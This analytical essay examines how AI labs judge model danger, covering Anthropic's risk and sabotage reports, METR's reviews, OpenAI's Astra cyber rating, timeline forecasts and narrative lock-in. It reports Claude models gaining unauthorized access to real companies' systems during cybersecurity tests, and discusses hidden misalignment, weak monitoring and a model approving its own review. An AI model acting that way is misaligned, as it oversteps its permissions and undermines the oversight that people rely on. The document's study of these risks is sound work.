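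They also reject the idea of existential risk from AI, which they think distracts from the harms that real systems cause, so their work is a poor guide to whether a lab's worst fears are justified. Their advice about bad news is useful either way, since a manager can suppress a warning about a biased hospital algorithm or about a model that escapes control.

The labs do resemble NASA in some respects. Staff work under schedule pressure, partly because they believe rivals are close behind. The warning signs they see are often ambiguous, and one team may read a log as evidence of a bug while another reads it as evidence of deception. The labs have also had near misses, such as the failures that led OpenAI to withdraw its long-task model from staff. Labs that practice iterative deployment, releasing models in steps and fixing problems as they appear, expect to learn from such events. NASA's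 engineers also studied the damage after each flight, and for years they mostly concluded that it was acceptable.

The Iraq case may more closely resemble how labs form beliefs about one another. Labs keep secrets, so staff have to judge a rival's progress from partial information. If they already expect a race, they can take a rival's silence as a sign that it is hiding a breakthrough, much as analysts took the lack of evidence of Iraqi weapons as proof that Iraq had hidden them well.

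All these cases are failures, however, and Jervis warns that studying only failures cannot establish what caused them. Hardy testified that the Challenger call was much like the discussions before many earlier launches, all of which had ended safely. Overruled doubts at a lab are therefore a reason to look harder at a decision, but they don't prove it was wrong.

The labs also lack a long operating record. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight, and its boosters closely resembled the earlier ones, so engineers could compare the damage from one flight to the next. A lab may replace its best model within months, and the new one can fail in ways the old one couldn't. Staff could still normalize a type of incident across different models, but they would have even less reason than the shuttle engineers did to assume that the next incident would be equally mild.

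AI labs also lack a settled engineering standard. The shuttle booster's design did not allow O-ring erosion, so any erosion was a deviation, and anyone could later look up what the design allowed. By contrast, the wording of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was still changing in 2026. An outsider who reads such a revision can't easily tell whether it reflects new knowledge or whether the company has merely grown used to a risk.

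The biggest gap is probably the lack of an independent investigator. The Senate staff investigating the Iraq estimate interviewed more than 200 people and received over 30,000 pages of documents, although the White House refused them the president's daily intelligence briefs. No public body has yet examined a lab's release decision in comparable depth, and the outside assessors now starting work at OpenAI are there by agreement with the company. Senior people can also learn from such an inquiry what they weren't told at the time. Lucas believed before the Challenger launch that everyone agreed to it, and he testified that he would have objected if he had known that Thiokol's engineers were almost unanimously against it.

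## How a lab agrees on how dangerous a model is

Anthropic publishes enough about its risk assessments for outsiders to follow one from the first test scores to the final sign-off. In early 2026 the company had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could take over the work of AI researchers. Anthropic fears that automated research could upset the balance of power between countries or, if the AI had dangerous goals of its own, lead to catastrophe. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated this risk "very low". People had to use their own judgment at every step to reach that rating, because the data alone were not enough to determine it.

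| Step | What they had to go on | What they had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | A score of 0.613 on a set of AI research tasks | Whether 0.6 was the right mark for a junior researcher |
| Expert reading | Survey answers from 16 technical staff | What a junior researcher does that the model can't |
| Draft report | Signs that AI progress had been fairly steady, which Anthropic held with low confidence | Whether AI research gives early warning of automation in other fields, such as weapons development |
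| Internal review | The draft and the evidence behind it | Whether the argument supports the rating |
| Executive decision | Ratings in words, such as "very low" | Whether the benefits justify the risks |

The person who designed the research tasks used their judgment to set the threshold at 0.6. A score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out that the model was as good as a junior researcher, but a higher score didn't prove that it was. Most of the company's other tests of this kind had also become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on the survey.

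### Sixteen colleagues

Anthropic's survey asked staff whether there was a better than 50% chance that Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. Anthropic deliberately included infrastructure and maintenance staff as well as researchers, though some of them had partly used earlier versions of the model. According to the February report, "none of the participants believed" that the model met the threshold. They said it could not manage an ambiguous week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organization to set priorities.

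Five of the 16 did not initially choose the lowest option, and Anthropic followed up with them in direct messages. It concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that one of the five never directly answered the question. It would have been more accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the text.

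METR also criticized the survey's design. Staff could see from its title and opening line that it would help decide whether the model had crossed a danger threshold. The crucial question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", and the lowest available answer was "<50% chance". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, even though few people would call a 40% chance very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

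Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could change the count in only one direction. If five people had misread the question, some of the other 11 might have misread it too, but nobody asked them. METR treated this as a minor problem and had no reason to think anyone had strongly pressured the five, although it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

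Even a well-designed survey of colleagues would measure their shared beliefs as well as what the model can do. The question is a forecast, so the answers depend on how fast respondents expect tools to improve and what they think a junior researcher is for. Several staff said the model had "raw power" but lacked taste, and people who learned what good research looks like at the same company are likely to find the same things lacking. Because they also use the same model and talk to one another about it, their 16 matching answers are not independent.

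The answers on productivity suggest that the yes-or-no result left out large differences in how staff experienced the model. They estimated that it raised their output by anywhere from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Some of this gap may reflect their different jobs. But staff with such different experiences could agree about the threshold partly because the survey gave them so few answers to choose from.

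The survey still has some value because people who use a model every day see failures that no standard test covers, and the weaknesses they named are specific enough to check. A lab could give the model a junior researcher's actual assignments for a month. It could also record each person's percentage and compare it with the outcome three months later. METR doubts that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, based on its experience running randomized trials with software developers.

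METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating any dangerous field of science. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It also objected that ruling out full automation was not enough, because progress could speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and humans only chose the direction.

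### When doubt counts as a yes

Anthropic had treated doubt differently in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had assessed whether the model could help someone with modest resources obtain a biological weapon, and could not show that the model had crossed the threshold for stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. It applied them anyway because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them.

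In the main experiment, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only the internet, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| | Average score | Compared with internet only (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |
| Threshold for stricter safeguards | 70% | 2.8 times |

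The 70% threshold is 2.8 × 25%. Opus 4 fell short of it, but its margin of error extends to 76%, which includes the threshold. Sonnet 4's margin extends only to 53%. These figures ignore any uncertainty about the internet-only group, but they help explain why Anthropic felt able to rule out the need for stricter safeguards for Sonnet 4 and not for Opus 4.

Other evidence was also mixed. Every plan written with Opus 4 contained critical failures. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned the model over three days and found that it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, though its errors would still have stopped many attackers.

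The rule lets a lab decide on safeguards while its staff still disagree about how dangerous the model is. A biologist who thinks the model is dangerous and an engineer who thinks it is harmless can both accept that nobody has proved it safe, which is enough for the rule to require safeguards. Thiokol's engineers faced the opposite burden of proof before the Challenger launch, when they had to show that launching was unsafe.

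But a lab that adds safeguards before it knows whether a model is dangerous has less reason to find out. Anthropic now applies stricter safeguards to every model at least as capable as Opus 4, and it saves the expensive trial for weaker models, where the result could change the decision. In February 2026 it was still citing the Opus 4 trial as evidence about Opus 4.6, and it admitted "significant uncertainty" about how much risk either model posed.

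The rule also protects people only if the safeguards work. Anthropic had classifiers, programs that block dangerous conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rated the company's models. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so reviewers had no record of the gap. The February report rated this risk "very low but not negligible" while the gap was open. Anthropic later raised the rating, according to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

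Anthropic expected the models after Claude Opus 4.5 to come close to the threshold for automated research, so it promised, in a statement quoted by SOFX (2026), to write a sabotage risk report for each new frontier model. This was a milder response than with Opus 4, when doubt about whether the model had reached a threshold led Anthropic to add safeguards.

OpenAI also took precautions under uncertainty when it rated the cyber capabilities of Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level, its highest. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning during training and tests.

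The company then spent 25 days looking for a firmer answer. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but it might have seen the answers in training. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did well on it, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. When experts had it attack a well-defended browser and operating system, it built working attacks on both. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

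People still had to interpret the rule. One route to Critical requires successful attacks on "many" well-defended systems, but the expert assessments OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation.

OpenAI's doubt lasted less than a month, while Anthropic's doubt about Opus 4 was still unresolved after nine. Part of the reason is probably that a model's ability to hack is easier to test than its ability to help someone build a bioweapon. A lab can let a model attack real software in a sealed environment, but it can't let volunteers build a real bioweapon, so Anthropic has to rely on plans, quizzes and other substitutes.

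A lab can still release a model with a high rating if it judges the safeguards good enough. OpenAI made that judgment about Astra on the day it confirmed the rating, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later. In tests that tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. That is a large improvement, but the figures don't show what refusal rate is high enough.

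### The critics inside Anthropic

In 2025, Anthropic rehearsed the internal review of its Risk Reports, using a report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. It asked its Alignment Stress-Testing team for an internal review and METR for an external one, as a trial of a possible "future accountability process" (Anthropic, 2025). No decision depended on the report, because the company had already determined that Opus 4 was below the relevant threshold.

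*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Two other employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote the internal review, and Anthropic published both internal and external criticism with the report. The dispute was about the argument and the evidence for it. Bowman's team did not endorse all of the reviewers' concerns, and it published without waiting for everyone to agree. Readers can therefore still find a colleague's objections on the record after the decision, whereas the Columbia engineers had no such record.

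The stress-testing team can read passages that the public can't, which gives it an advantage over most outsiders. For its report on Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, Anthropic also asked internal and external reviewers whether its redactions were appropriate. But the team's members work for the company they are criticizing and share much of their colleagues' training and vocabulary. They are probably better at spotting a weak step in the argument than an assumption that everyone at the company makes.

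METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (28 October 2025) was not entirely separate either, because METR had access to a draft of the internal review. METR's review warned of possible overconfidence, and seeing the draft may have helped METR find problems. But where the two reviews agree, readers can't treat them as two independent opinions. A lab could avoid this by collecting both reviews before either group sees the other's.

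In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), Claude also reviews the misalignment assessment. A model may well catch errors that tired human reviewers miss, but its approval is weak evidence on the central question of whether it is hiding dangerous goals, because a model hiding such goals would have strong reason to approve.

### One rating, several reasons

The August report covered models up to 15 July, including one that only staff could use. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", but conceded that the evidence could plausibly have supported the old rating too. Seven weeks before the report came out, Anthropic (2026) had corrected a system card's summary from "low" to "very low" because the summary did not match the card's text. Neither phrase is defined by a probability, so two people can agree on a rating while having quite different probabilities in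 mind.

The argument behind the rating is a chain of claims. One is that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely". Four other claims support it. Two of them, based on earlier models and on tests of the models' alignment, are that such misalignment is "unlikely". The other two, based on adversarial experiments and on the training process, are that it is "somewhat unlikely".

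Four modest claims can add up to a strong one if they are independent enough. Suppose that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and that someone starts with no view either way. If the four lines of evidence are fully independent, the odds multiply: 0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.25 is about 0.018, or a probability of just under 2%. If all four reflect the same evidence, the probability stays at around 20%. The authors have to judge where it falls between those figures, because no test can determine it exactly.

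In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

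The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but did not remove anything, and METR did not change any conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

In a hypothetical example of why the reasons matter, two reviewers multiply the chance that a model has dangerous goals, the chance that it is capable enough to cause a catastrophe by pursuing them, and the chance that the safeguards fail.

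| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Model has dangerous goals | 1% | 20% |
| It is capable enough | 20% | 1% |
| Safeguards fail | 50% | 50% |
| Risk now | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Risk if the next model is 60% likely to be capable enough | 0.3% | 6% |

Both reviewers would sign the same rating today, but when a stronger model arrives, A's estimate triples and B's rises sixtyfold. An executive who saw only the first rating would have no warning of this disagreement. METR's position is closer to B's, because METR was mainly reassured by limits on capability, which the company is working to remove.

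A similar split appeared in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This time METR had extensive access to private data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very unsure what to make of it. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't judge who is right.

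METR's access to Anthropic has grown. Since 15 October, six of its staff have had almost the same use of internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small to be an effective check and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away, and quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. Those ties haven't stopped METR from publicly criticizing Anthropic's reasoning several times, but they do make its agreement less informative than that of a reviewer without them.

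Outside reviewers can also help simply by asking for material. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

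Anthropic published its February report on that model before it found the incident. METR (2026) also reviewed the model before then, in March, and agreed that its sabotage risk was very low, partly because weeks of public use had passed without a major incident. The January case happened in a test with the usual cyber safeguards off, so it doesn't contradict METR's point about public use, but it does show that whether a model's record looks clean depends on how thoroughly someone has searched. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

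## How expected dates for advanced AI become planning assumptions

METR rated the risk from Anthropic's July models as low mainly because their capabilities were limited. How long people expect that reassurance to last depends on their timeline, meaning their belief about when AI will reach a particular level of ability. Staff have no authoritative source for such a date, so they get it from their leaders, company goals, graphs of past progress and online forecasts. Once enough people plan around a date, their plans can help AI reach that level by then.

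### How a promise becomes a target

The sociology of expectations, which Harro van Lente and Arie Rip helped develop in the 1990s, studies how claims about a future technology change what people do now. Van Lente's central claim in *Promising technology* (1993) is that people turn promises into requirements. According to Barkett (2026) in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) argue in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* that a promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make it more likely to come true. Managers then treat the promised date as a deadline and a team that misses it as having failed, even if the date began as a guess.

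Moore's law is the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year and predicted this would continue. He later changed the interval to two years. A new generation of chips needs machines, materials and designs from many companies at about the same time, so from the 1990s the industry published roadmaps of what each future generation would require.

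Suppose a company is designing a chip to sell in four years. If it expects the number of transistors to double every 24 months, it aims for four times today's number. Rivals who expect a doubling every 18 months aim for 2^(48/18), or about 6.3 times. No company wants to have planned for the slower rate, so they all spend money on the faster one, which helps bring it about. Mollick (2006) describes how predictions made with Moore's law became production goals, which then reinforced the law. Moore called it "something that almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", as quoted in van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

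Nobody can say how much of the progress came from the belief, because there was no chip industry without it to compare against. Smaller transistors were also cheaper, so companies had reason to shrink them anyway. An expectation can speed up work that is already feasible, but it can't remove a technical obstacle by itself, and many promises fail despite money and effort. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

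### The dates in circulation

Many of the dates refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people at most mental work. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI would arrive within five years. The three "missed" verdicts in the table come from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned scorecard.

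| Forecast | Date named | When named | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI: AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | 2024 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI: AI agents join the workforce | 2025 | January 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic: AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | March 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei: "powerful capabilities" | 2027 to early 2028 | January 2025 | Open |
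| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind: AGI | 2028 to 2030 | January 2025 | Open |
| OpenAI: automated research intern | September 2026 | October 2025 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | March 2028 | October 2025 | Open |
| *AI 2027*: superhuman AI | 2027 as the likeliest year | April 2025 | Open; measured progress was at about 75% of the scenario's pace in July |
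| Extrapolated curves: AI that outdoes a lab's human researchers | July 2027 to mid-2028 | November 2026 | Open |

OpenAI's two dates are the clearest case of a promise becoming a requirement. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reports that Altman presented them on a livestream in October 2025. He also said the company might miss the second one, according to The Gentle Light. AI Productivity's summary of press reporting, *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026), says that OpenAI had refocused its entire research operation on the goal by March 2026.

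In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal on time. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company both set the target and judged the result, and its data were mixed. Its research staff used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Staff also had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

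*AI 2027* came from outside the labs, although its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. It described in detail how AI could take over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-authors later stressed that 2027 was their mode, the most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance reached 50%, were somewhat later. A reader who remembers only the title could easily plan for 2027 as if it were the median.

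The forecasters have since revised their dates in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that a company would choose to keep over its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they now expect AI that does research better than the best human teams at some point in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

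The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped progress up by a factor of 1.7 (about 2^0.8). METR would not have been surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, which by the same calculation implies a speedup from AI alone of 1.2 to 2.4 times. Most readers can't check the new forecast because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic's own staff could easily mistake it for independent confirmation of their impressions, although it relies heavily on evidence from their own company.

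Other dates come from extending a curve, such as the growth in METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or how sharply the curve should bend upward. Small differences in these assumptions change the forecast date a lot. The table shows when the time horizon would reach two longer lengths, assuming it was three hours in April 2026.

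| | Horizon doubles every 4 months | Horizon doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | March 2028 | August 2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | May 2029 | September 2031 |

Two teams could look at the same graph and choose dates more than three years apart, without either making an arithmetical mistake.

### How insiders and outsiders have done

Most outside forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress. The table includes superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments.

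| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | 2.3% (superforecasters, 2022); 8.6% (specialists, 2022) | Yes, in July 2025 |
| When will AI solve a famous open problem in mathematics? | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2025 | 40% (median of an online survey) | 40.7% |
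| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion (same survey) | $30.4 billion |
| When will AI match top human forecasters? | 2028 (superforecasters); 2030 (experts); 2033 (public) | Statistically level with skilled forecasters by July 2026 |

The Olympiad figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, and the mathematics survey comes from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Epoch AI analysed the online survey, which drew 421 people, most of whom had short timelines. The last row combines dates from Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* with a later result from de Neufville (2026), *Tetlock Among the Machines*. The superforecasters in that row were the most optimistic group but were still too cautious.

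Company leaders made the opposite mistake, but Todd thinks they were only slightly too optimistic. If they promised something in six months, assuming it would take six to 18 months would have worked fairly well. Their record looks much worse in the AI Forecast Ledger, where only one of the five forecasts settled by September came true. But the ledger selected the most prominent predictions, and it counts a forecast that was a few months early as just as wrong as one that never came true. For planning, the size of the error matters more. A lab that relied on the leaders would have prepared somewhat too soon, while one that relied on the surveyed researchers would have expected a famous mathematical result 28 years too late.

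Leaders did worse when their forecasts depended on how quickly other people would adopt AI. Altman's forecast about agents and Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code both required millions of workers and companies to change how they worked. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on total output and employment by now. Revenue doesn't fit this pattern, because companies adopted paid AI faster than even the enthusiasts in the online survey expected.

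A good record of forecasting AI benchmarks doesn't prove that someone's date for AGI is right. Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 forecast AI progress in 2025 no better than those who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. Insiders can reasonably claim to have judged the recent pace better than most outsiders, but that only modestly supports their views on when AI will surpass people or how dangerous it will be.

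The wider field has moved towards earlier dates as well. The median researcher in a survey published in 2018 expected human-level AI in 2061, and by 2023 the median was 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether this reflects new evidence or an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. Only the 2023 forecast fits that habit, because it put human-level AI 24 years away, while the earlier one put it more than 40 years away. A forecast made from habit should get later as time passes. OpenAI has not moved its March 2028 goal so far, which was 29 months away when announced and 18 months away in September 2026.

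### Shared evidence or shared belief

Lab staff work with models that the public hasn't seen, so they may agree because they have all seen the same impressive results. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of whom worked or had worked at leading labs. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth. Of the 182 people invited, 25 took part, and they may take the idea more seriously than most.

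This divide between insiders and outsiders could come from private evidence. It could also arise because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join a lab, where they then hear the same arguments every day. A model's release offers one way to tell. If insiders based their forecasts on the model's unpublished results, outsiders' forecasts should move towards theirs once outsiders can test the model themselves. If outsiders change their forecasts only after reading an influential essay, persuasion is the better explanation.

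Events since the interviews fit the first pattern fairly well. De Neufville, a forecaster who had doubted that AI could compete with the best people, changed his mind after models solved important open problems in mathematics. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from AI labs, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, but also Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other academics. Concern about the subject isn't confined to labs, though the co-authors may disagree about dates.

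Not everyone at a lab has access to its newest model, so the lab could run a sharper test by asking employees with and without access when they expect advanced AI. It should ask them privately, before they discuss their answers. If both groups give the same date, the model's results probably aren't what convinced them. The METR staff with employee-like access to Anthropic could also record their forecasts before and after seeing internal evidence.

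Private evidence should help lab staff most in predicting the near future. Field and colleagues note that OpenAI spent six months on safety work and other preparation before releasing GPT-4. With a lead of about that length, staff can know a lot about next year's products but much less about 2030. If they agree as closely about 2030 as about next spring, shared belief probably explains more of their agreement about 2030.

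### What a short timeline does to a plan

Suppose a lab can fund only one of two safety projects. One builds better monitoring software in six months and has a value of 1. The other studies how models work internally, takes four years and has a value of 3. Each is useful only if it finishes before advanced AI arrives, and the chance of arrival is the same every month. The chance of finishing in time is then 0.5^(project length / median time to arrival).

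| | Median arrival in 18 months | Median arrival in 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month project | 0.79 × 1 = 0.79 | 0.96 × 1 = 0.96 |
| Four-year programme | 0.16 × 3 = 0.47 | 0.71 × 3 = 2.12 |

The monitoring software looks better on the short timeline, while the research programme is worth more than twice as much on the long one. Each choice is sensible given the expected date. But a lab that believes every year that advanced AI is 18 months away will never start the programme, even if eight years pass and the lab could have finished it twice. Some staff may hope that AI will do the slow research for them, which makes skipping the programme seem like less of a loss.

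A delay also seems longer when the timeline is short. Three months is about 17% of 18 months but only about 3% of eight years. Someone who accepts the race argument will see a shorter timeline as a reason to avoid delay, because each lost month is a larger share of the time left to stay ahead. Lifland and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their 2027 date, because they think companies are not on track to align advanced AI. They call it incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow development. A near date makes the decision about delay more urgent, but people's beliefs about rivals and duty determine what they decide.

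Labs can also keep putting resources toward a target during a delay. In the work OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after the company restricted work on Astra in August 2026. But researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. A manager who counts the days when work on one model stopped would therefore overestimate how much research slowed overall.

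### The case that short timelines are a sales story

In *From the AI company storybook*, Dahlgren argues that nobody would invest in a company that needed two decades to develop its product. An early date helps a company raise money, and the idea that AGI is inevitable reassures investors and gives staff a common purpose. "AGI" is also vague enough that a company can change what counts as achieving it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that people fill an uncertain future with fictions that stabilize promises and make AGI seem definite.

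Companies do compete through stories. According to Platformer's column *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, OpenAI's chief revenue officer told staff in April 2026 that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and that OpenAI's "positive message" would win. The column argues that company leaders' warnings were still honest, citing the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find flaws in decades-old software. Its writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

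Since 2022, early dates for AI capabilities have mostly proved more accurate than the later ones given by people with nothing to sell, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the early dates were only a sales pitch. *AI 2027* also uses its short timeline to argue for a pause, which is a poor way to promote the industry. A sales motive better explains why leaders announce dates so publicly and word them so flexibly than why they choose those dates.

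Leaders can also sincerely believe in a date that helps them raise money. Barkett compared essays that Altman and Amodei published in late 2024 and found that both presented AGI as historically inevitable and their own companies as indispensable to making it go well. He accepts that this may reassure investors, but argues that writing such essays also helps the leaders become recognized as stewards of the technology and gives them interests that fit that role. His method can't show whether readers, or the leaders themselves, believed the essays. Comparing the dates that leaders give investors with those in their internal budgets would be one way to check what the leaders believe. A leader who privately expected AGI in 2045 would have little reason to sign contracts that pay off only if it arrives by 2030.

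## Why a lab's story is hard to revise, and what has changed it

A lab that signs data centre contracts because it expects AGI by 2030 makes that date harder to give up. Narrative lock-in means that a shared account has become hard to revise even when the evidence contradicts it. Money already spent is one cause. Public promises, interdependent routines, and an account vague enough to fit any evidence can also cause it.

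### How an account becomes costly to give up

People defend a position more firmly once they have taken it in front of others. In a 1955 experiment, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard had students judge the lengths of lines while other people gave wrong answers. Students who had first written down and signed their own judgment gave way less often than those who had not committed to an answer. Labs commit themselves far more publicly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits chose the company for a particular safety practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. If he abandoned the story behind those practices, he would be going back on the reason many employees gave for joining.

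In 1976, Barry Staw tested what people do after an investment goes wrong. He asked 240 business students to play a company's financial vice-president. Half of them chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, and the others learned that someone else had chosen. Some then read that the chosen division had done well, and others that it had done badly. All of them divided another $20 million between the two divisions. The table shows the average amount they gave to the division chosen first.

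| | Division did well | Division did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Student had chosen it | $9.18 million | $13.07 million |
| Someone else had chosen it | $8.35 million | $9.43 million |

A struggling division's need for money didn't depend on who had chosen it, so the extra $3.64 million from students who had made the choice themselves suggests that they were justifying their earlier decision. Staw's students were spending imaginary money, and the result may not carry over to labs. If it does, founders should find it hardest to give up the founding argument, and new employees should find it easier.

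An organization can also get stuck without anyone making a mistake. Jörg Sydow, Georg Schreyögg and Jochen Koch set out a theory of organizational path dependence in 2009. At first managers have many options. Then some event starts a process that reinforces itself, and the options narrow. In the end the organization keeps to one pattern of decisions even when a better one is available. Four mechanisms drive the process:

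- Rules become more useful as more people follow them.
- Practices fit together, so changing one spoils the others.
- People get better at whatever they repeat.
- People join in because they expect others to.

At a lab, the release schedule determines the sales targets, and sales pay for the chips. Engineers get faster at shipping models, and recruits choose the company they expect to win. Each step is reasonable, but together they make a year's pause very expensive. Sydow and his co-authors expect lock-in to leave some room for variation.

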